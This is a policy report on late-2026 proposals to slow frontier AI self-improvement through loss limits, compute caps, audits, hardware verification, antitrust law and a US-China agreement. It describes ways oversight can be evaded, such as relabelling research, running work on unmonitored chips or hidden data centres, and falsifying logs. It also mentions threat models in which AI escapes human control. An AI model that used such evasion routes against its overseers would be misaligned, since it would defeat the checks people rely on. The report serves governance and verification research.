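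Evasion is easy because loss is an average, and a few terrible predictions raise it a great deal. If a developer trained a model to give the correct word a probability of one in a million in 1 per cent of cases, the model's loss would rise by about 0.13, undoing about ten months of OpenAI's recent progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot this at once but would find subtler cases harder to judge, such as a company that changes what its models learn to predict for a good technical reason.

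Comparing companies' models is difficult because each company divides text into tokens (words and word fragments) differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 105. If one company's software splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, the losses per token are 0.70 and 0.525, and the second model appears to be far beyond the limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would affect Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that the measure is easy to adjust and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

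They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by words or characters instead of tokens removes the problem. But the companies also test their models on different text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan says only the shapes of the two curves are comparable for now, not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

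They conclude that the proposal would be good but worse than the alternatives. Better pretraining may no longer be necessary for an intelligence explosion. They find it plausible that companies could reach a superhuman AI researcher by further training their existing models, and that it could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers limits on research compute, followed by waiting periods.

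### Less compute for capability research

Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project offer the most detailed plan of this kind. Under it, a company would shift compute from capability research to customers and safety once an auditor had checked its published figures. They illustrate this with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customers' conversations later used for training | 66% | 20% |
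| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that does little for capabilities, such as some safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A one-year delay is plausible, but only under certain assumptions. A company that cuts research from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute keeps 23 per cent of its former research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to the old level after about 13 months, then keeps growing as it would have without the cut, but 13 months later. How much this delays the explosion depends on how far away the explosion was and on whether the cap also covers the chips that AI researchers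 run on.

| Time to the explosion without a cap | Delay if the cap limits only experiments | Delay if it limits AI researchers too |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 10 months | 12 months |

The middle column uses Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for compute, with an elasticity of 1, and the last column assumes that progress is proportional to research compute. Dean and Larsen count internal AI agents that help with capability research, so the last column is closer to their plan. Neither column accounts for AI getting better at research over time, which could lengthen or shorten the delay.

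The delay also depends on the share of compute a company starts with in capability research. If that share were only half, the same cap would delay the company by at most about 10 months. The delay depends more on how fast total compute grows. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the maximum delay would rise from 13 months to 26.

Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. By the same arithmetic, that would put research compute about 22 months behind. Their proposal avoided having to define safety research by letting a company use the 25 per cent for anything, as long as it published nearly all of the code and results. Few companies would put much effort into improvements that their competitors could copy the next day.

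After the shift, Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company would have 2.7 times as much compute to sell. Such an increase would have helped Anthropic greatly during its compute shortage in 2026, but a developer with few customers would have to rent out its chips or leave them idle.

### International caps

Dean and Larsen think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy, and they name two possibilities.

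The AI Futures Project's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development as part of a broader set of policies. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates its own companies. Lifland and colleagues have since said it may be better to start with domestic regulation and then expand to other countries, because the US government could require its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation.

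The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Under its draft agreement of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would have prohibited it.

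Even a cap this low would not limit capabilities for long by itself. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will be achievable within MIRI's limit in about two and a half years. MIRI's agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban makes the agreement far more intrusive than a rule about chips, since much of this research needs only a few people and a small cluster. The agreement is also the only one of these plans meant to stop the advance altogether, which is what Häggström wants.

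The American and Chinese governments are far from such an agreement. So far they have arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents and the "minimum guardrails" announced in Shenzhen.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang, or stock of unused chips, can cancel the time gained by a limit on self-improvement. In Gan's model, it also makes a joint pause harder to sustain.

Suppose the number of chips grows fourfold a year and better methods make each chip three times as useful each year, so the effective compute behind the largest training run grows twelvefold a year. A dangerous capability needs 144 times the effective compute of today's largest run, which companies would reach in two years. A government now freezes the size of training runs for those two years and then lifts the freeze completely.

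| What keeps growing during the freeze | Jump when the freeze ends | Dangerous capability arrives | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 144-fold | Month 24 | None |
| Chips only | 16-fold | Month 35 | 11 months |
| Methods only | 9-fold | Month 37 | 13 months |
| Neither | None | Month 48 | 24 months |

In the top row, the freeze gains no time, and the world goes straight from today's models to dangerous ones with no chance to study anything in between, which is worse for safety research than steady progress would have been. In the bottom row, the freeze gains its full two years. Stored-up methods do about as much harm here as stored-up chips, which is why Larsen and colleagues would be much keener on Pachocki's limit if it also restricted research into better pretraining. Someone could also steal or leak unused methods, and a rival not observing the limit could then use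 them at once.

The table exaggerates the jump somewhat. The largest runs take three or four months, and methods that companies have tried only on small models may fail on a model 144 times larger. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, unless they had already signed contracts. Anthropic's purchase commitments run to 2045, so its chips would keep arriving for some time.

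An overhang requires a resource to keep growing under the limit, and it causes a jump only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody breaks it. If the government in the example let training runs grow again at the old rate of twelvefold a year, the dangerous capability would arrive in month 48 regardless of how many chips had accumulated. Larsen and colleagues make this point in reply to critics of loss limits, and add that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the time gained while it held. But a gradual release works only while the government is in control, and a limit might well end because a rival breaks it or a new administration abandons it.

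Each plan would let companies build up a different reserve that could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Under a waiting period, the reserve is one finished model, so the jump is never larger than one generation's improvement. Under a loss limit, it is pretraining methods and chips, though less would build up than under a limit on all capabilities, since companies could keep improving their models after pretraining. Under a cap on research's share of compute, the chips would be used to serve customers, but a company could move them back to research. Raising the share from 15 per cent to 66 per cent would multiply its research compute by 4.4 and, with Greenblatt's weights, roughly double its pace of progress. The company would have to turn away a large part of its paying customers, which should deter most companies unless they thought they were close to winning.

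### The argument for slowing down

People who favour these limits rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The limit actually slows capability research.
2. Slower capability research gives safety work more time before models become dangerous.
3. Companies and governments use that time well.
4. Rivals who are less careful do not take the lead in the meantime.

If any of the four is false, the limit may accomplish nothing or do harm.

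How much a limit would slow research depends mostly on its size. Anthropic's 14 days would barely slow it, while a 15 per cent cap on research compute would slow it considerably if auditors could enforce it. Developers could get round each of the proposals, whether through older models, reinforcement learning or relabelled research. Larsen and colleagues reply that egregious cheating would probably be discovered and that developers could then amend the standard. Their answer is reasonable if progress is slow enough to leave time for amendments. It is weaker for voluntary rules, since Anthropic describes its own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and can end them at any time.

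Limiting self-improvement might not give safety work more time, because AI speeds up safety research too. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If results like this were common, holding back better models might slow safety research as much as capability research.

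They are not common yet. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks there is plenty to learn from existing models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine". On this point the waiting period is better designed than the other plans, because it withholds a new model from capability researchers and gives it to safety researchers.

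*Whether anyone uses the time well* depends partly on effort. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This work takes people away from capability research while the company is racing its competitors, so it is much better evidence of effort than a promise. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but reportedly never delivered it and disbanded the team within a year.

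It is harder to know when the work is finished. Stein-Perlman objects that nobody can get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even when it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. Pachocki's plan at least ties each limit to a milestone, but companies under commercial pressure would help decide what counts as reaching it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that independent assessors should eventually estimate each company's risk directly, with a ceiling of, for example, 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that ceiling for a year would have run a cumulative existential risk of about 11 per cent. Probably nobody could measure the risk to within a few percentage points, let alone to within 1.

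The objection that Amodei himself takes most seriously is that rivals might overtake American developers. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, the one-year delay that Dean and Larsen project would use up that whole lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. That is probably true to some extent, but in Gan's model the follower also borrows most of its ideas and still catches up within 12 months if the leader stops.

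American rivals are closer. A sceptic quoted in Scientific American predicted in mid-2026 that Elon Musk "would never slow down", even leaving China aside. Parekh reports that Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all welcomed Amodei's September essay within hours, though agreeing with an essay doesn't commit them to anything. The day before Amodei announced his six-week delay, Google DeepMind attributed the latest jump in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

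Amodei wants a federal law because it would bind all the American companies at once. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Trump administration dismissed the September plan. The prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist it.

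The premises are also in tension, because a longer delay gives safety work more time but uses up more of the lead. Whether a delay could be long enough to help much and short enough to protect the lead depends on how quickly safety research can make progress, and none of the projections includes an estimate of that.

### Critics of pacing

Häggström thinks the approach is far too weak. In September he compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay he raised the proposed speed from 50 to 85. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors do the same, so he sees no excuse for Anthropic to adopt 14 days when it recommends 60 to 90.

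Häggström's criticism of the 14-day wait is hard to answer on Amodei's own terms, because the wait gains a few weeks and Amodei asked for a year or two. His case for Anthropic stopping alone is weaker. Stopping would gain the world time only if the other companies were well behind or followed Anthropic's example, and American companies are only a few months apart. Häggström's side hopes that a company that stopped would shock the public and governments into action, which could happen, but nobody can say how likely it is.

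The political scientist David Karpf objects that companies should not be setting their own pace. Anthropic, a newly listed company with enormous compute bills, chose the length of its wait, decides which of its models count, and will judge in January whether its progress on safety is good enough to resume training. Amodei agrees that the industry should not regulate itself, and most of his principles would hand these decisions to governments and outside testers. Still, the chief executive of a regulated company would have written the first draft of the rules. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, is more dismissive, and said in mid-2026 that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement.

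Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the pace of research is the right thing to worry about. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate much of AI research. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and think the speed of that change will determine how soon AI's effects are felt. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

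Software security offers some support for their view. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks with selected partners, and that fixing them became the bottleneck. More programmers to repair old software would have helped whatever happened to the next model. Resilience also needs no agreement with China and leaves no overhang. It offers much less protection if a system escapes human control within months, as Häggström and the AI Futures Project fear, because hospitals, banks and power companies cannot rebuild their defences that fast. If they are right about the speed, a limit would be needed to give them time to build resilience.

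## Audits and court cases: whether rivals can hold each other to a limit

A company that slows its research while a rival secretly carries on gives up its lead for nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore have little reason to accept any of the limits proposed in late 2026 unless each can check that the others are complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, firms hold back more easily when they can quickly see what their rivals are doing.

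Even a limit on something other than compute requires checking how companies use compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company can get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Under a waiting period, for example, an inspector might confirm that a company's main research cluster runs only the old model, while the new model designs experiments in a data centre the inspector doesn't know about. Only an extreme measure, such as switching the chips off, could work without a record of how companies use them.

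### An audit of compute

The audit that Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 starts with a log in which the company records every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also records the code and data. If an AI agent starts an experiment, the log entry identifies the agent, so an auditor could trace a training run back through several agents to the person who started them.

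AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield are not very concerned about how reviewers label activities that use very little compute, since mistakes there hardly change the total. They suggest dropping an exemption, such as the one for narrow safety work, if reviewers keep disagreeing about it.

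The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, in a disclosure that an outside auditor verifies. The disclosure includes the company's method, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that the company did not count as capability research, which the company picks at random with probability proportional to their compute.

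The random sample is quite a strong check. If mislabelled research made up 5 per cent of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 79 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, a single report would include one about 45 per cent of the time, but a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include at least one. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project improves capabilities.

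Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement would have serious consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible. Chief executives and boards would then have a personal reason to make sure their staff got the numbers right.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would stop a company determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure. That figure is a projection rather than a result from a working audit, and its importance depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6 per cent of total compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap could use 21 per cent for capability research, or 1.4 times the permitted amount. For a company that started at 66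 per cent and doubled its total compute every six months, the cap would then set research compute back by about 10 months instead of 13. If the error is 6 per cent of the research figure, the true share would be under 16 per cent and the cap would lose almost none of its effect.

Dean and Larsen worry most that a company will do research on outside compute that the log does not cover, or label capability research as something else. Executives could also lie, or employees could deceive their executives. Suppliers' records would help detect some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so an auditor could compare the hours in the log with the bills from Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips and has no such independent bill, so its auditor would need records for all of Google's chips.

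### Checks on the hardware

An audit of this kind works only if the company keeps an honest log, so researchers are also looking for evidence that a company cannot edit. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 review by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, lists four kinds of check: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, devices in or around the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. The board considers compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to prove much about it to an outsider.

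Reporting by cloud companies would need the least new technology. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. Banks have a similar duty to check their customers' identities. The board considers the scheme technically feasible, but developers could avoid it by renting chips in a country that had not joined. It would also work poorly for Google, which is both developer and provider. At first it would cover only large training runs, so it would miss most research compute.

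Inspectors can also visit data centres, count the chips and measure how much power they draw. They can then work out the most computing a site could do, but they learn little about what the computing is for.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a test of a more revealing measurement. The method compares the electric current flowing into a chip with a reference recording of the work its owner has declared. With a complete reference, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods when a chip was doing prohibited training. The check fails if the reference is corrupt, so an inspector would have to supervise the original recording and keep it safe.

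False alarms could be as much of a problem as missed violations. Even a monitor that gave only one false alarm per million checks would produce 144 a day if it checked each of 100,000 chips once a minute.

Other methods are designed for rivals who do not trust each other's equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the network that serves a developer's machines and a separate computing environment to analyse what they record. This environment would have to give one side an accurate report without revealing anything about the other beyond what both had agreed to share. Both sides would guard the equipment physically and repeat calculations to detect tampering. They would need to repeat only a small sample. If checkers re-ran one job in a thousand at random, a developer that falsified 5,000 jobs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of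 escaping notice.

| Check | What it could establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, site visits and power records | Where large data centres are and roughly how many chips they hold | Usable now |
| Outside audit of company logs | How a company divides its compute, if the log is complete | Proposed in detail |
| Confidential computing, which runs agreed code on data that stays secret | The result of a test, without revealing the model | Available on recent chips, but probably not secure against every state |
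| Supply current | Whether a chip is doing the declared work | Tested by researchers |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Whether a developer's declarations are accurate | Design on paper |
| Tamper-detecting power and bandwidth meters | Energy use and communication between chips | Proposed as an addition to existing hardware |
| Verification built into new chips | Potentially any property of a calculation | Proposed, with experts divided on whether it can work |

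More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but most of the methods are still far from routine use. The UN board found that the most optimistic experts thought hardware checks between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought they were impossible. A limit that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on human auditors, company records and whistleblowers.

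### What companies accepted in 2026

Anthropic has gone further than a yearly audit by letting outsiders work inside the company. Amodei promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and by November the company had begun working with them. An evaluator who talks to researchers every day might notice a project missing from the log, which someone reading a published report could not. But this access is of limited use to the public if the company controls what gets published. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment and dropped the part that would have checked how it divides its compute.

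The other main development was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement of 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories besides President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

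Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now promised to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

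Neither the accord's four layers nor the new deadlines cover compute. A company could double its research compute and still comply fully if auditors found all its safety controls working. The accord could still be a useful start, because auditors already working inside the companies could later audit compute too. Nvidia's signature could also help, since its sales records would give auditors an independent count of many of the chips.

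Finding qualified auditors may take time. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal relies on certified assessors who do not exist yet. Khan suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

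The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competitors can discuss tests for dangerous behaviour with fairly little legal risk, but they might be breaking the law if they used the same meetings to agree on how much research each would do.

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and judge less clear-cut agreements by their effect on competition. A joint cap on research compute would delay better models, so customers could argue that it restricts output and innovation. In 1969 the US government challenged a similar delay when it accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled.

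A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court did not accept that competition itself could be the danger, and said that arguments for exempting an industry should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

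On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers' evidence includes public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development.

Public support alone looks like a weak basis for the case. American law lets competitors jointly ask the government for regulation, and it lets them behave alike as long as each decides for itself. The defendants have not behaved much alike, either. Anthropic, for example, postponed its next generation of models on its own.

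Public statements can still carry legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its rival to stop competing on price. A chief executive who publicly offers to cap research if named competitors do the same might run a similar risk. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers have reason to be cautious even about weak claims.

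Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work does not need to wait for one. Altman is probably right about much of this work, such as sharing test methods or warning each other about attacks. A waiver matters far more if the companies discuss how fast each of them may develop AI.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to this question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies that the government did not intend to sue, but customers could still sue, so the September case would still have been possible.

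A federal law would avoid most of the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stay under a cap, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. Without a law, published audits might still help, because one company could adopt a limit, prove that it was keeping to it, and leave its competitors to decide for themselves. Dean and Larsen hope that this would start a "race to the top". But the first company to act takes all of the competitive risk.

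In November 2026 nonprofit organisations went to court for the opposite purpose, to stop the development of more capable systems. A court order would bind companies without any agreement between them. But American courts generally want strong evidence of likely and irreparable harm before they order a company to stop something, and experts disagree widely about the danger from the next generation of models. An order would also cover only the companies in the case, and the court would need a way to check their compute. In early December the subscribers' case was eleven weeks old and the nonprofits' case five weeks old at most. Lawsuits of this size often take years, so a company planning for 2027 can't count on a final ruling in either.

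### Whether limits would protect today's leaders

Agreements among market leaders draw suspicion under competition law partly because they can keep newcomers out. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal, in which OpenAI promises to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Audits and tests before release would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to become a frontier developer. Khan thinks the effect depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays for compliance, and the proposal specifies neither.

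A large company can easily afford an audit, but a smaller one may find it harder. If a compute audit cost $10 million a year, it would add about 0.03 per cent to Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. For MiniMax, the same sum would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on research compute. Governments could reduce this difference by paying for the audits or by charging companies in proportion to their compute.

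Supporters of limits reply that the leaders have the most to lose, since the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This is true while a newcomer is below the threshold, but less so once the newcomer crosses it. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a newcomer has 25, and both want to spend 66 per cent on capability research.

| Rule | Leader's research compute | Newcomer's research compute |
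|---|---|---|
| No limit | 66 | 16.5 |
| 15 per cent cap on the leader only | 15 | 16.5 |
| 15 per cent cap on both | 15 | 3.75 |
| Ceiling of 15 units for each company | 15 | 15 |

While the newcomer is exempt, it can do slightly more research than a leader four times its size. Once the cap applies to both, the newcomer loses more than three-quarters of its research compute and the leader's fourfold advantage returns. A newcomer might therefore deliberately stay just below the threshold.

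An absolute ceiling would treat newcomers better, because it would let them catch up and would tighten automatically for companies whose total compute was growing. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to cut corners on safety. A government that chose an absolute ceiling to promote competition would therefore need stricter safety rules as well.

The charge of entrenchment is most convincing when the leading companies help design the rules. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government agency and the companies it measures would together develop the methods for measuring self-improvement. Khan warns that whoever knows the most about the technology could influence an agency that keeps revising its standards, and recommends public consultation before each change. A more basic problem, according to Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), is that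 nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice. Until that is settled, opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

### What an agreement with China would need

A government can enforce limits on companies in its own country. American prosecutors can demand a company's records, judges can fine it for false disclosures, and the law can protect employees who report violations. The American and Chinese governments have no such powers over each other's companies. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states may be able to reach an agreement only if each can tell whether the others are complying. The Center for Humane Technology likewise argues that the United States and China need new verification technology before they can agree on red lines for dangers such as recursive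 self-improvement.

Rivals would probably need more detail than a domestic audit publishes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it is not enough to verify totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference. One reason is that a country could keep to an agreed split while using its inference compute to run thousands of AI researchers. Inspectors would have to know what the models were doing, which both governments would want to keep secret, especially if the agreement covered military systems. Exempting those systems would give each side an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

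The UN board suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive computing. It also says rivals would have to inspect hardware and software for backdoors and protect chips from tampering on their way to the data centre. Designs that work on Nvidia's chips would need counterparts for Huawei's.

An agreement would also have to start from a reliable count of existing chips, and smuggling into China makes that count hard to get. If the inspectors' starting count were too low by 100,000 chips, a cluster of that size could stay outside the agreement without any chips appearing to be missing.

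The two governments would also need a procedure for ambiguous results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, part of the same work as the system overview, cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs. It recommends that both sides test the system for typical false alarms in advance and agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a clear finding of error or cheating. The two governments' existing incident hotline could carry the first message in such a procedure, but not the evidence needed to settle the matter.

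*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes monitoring methods that one country can use alone from those that need both countries' cooperation. Satellites belong to the first group and can show that a data centre exists or has shut down. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. Until then, the two countries could verify a shutdown much more easily than the partial limits that most American proposals favour, but a shutdown would also cut off ordinary customers.
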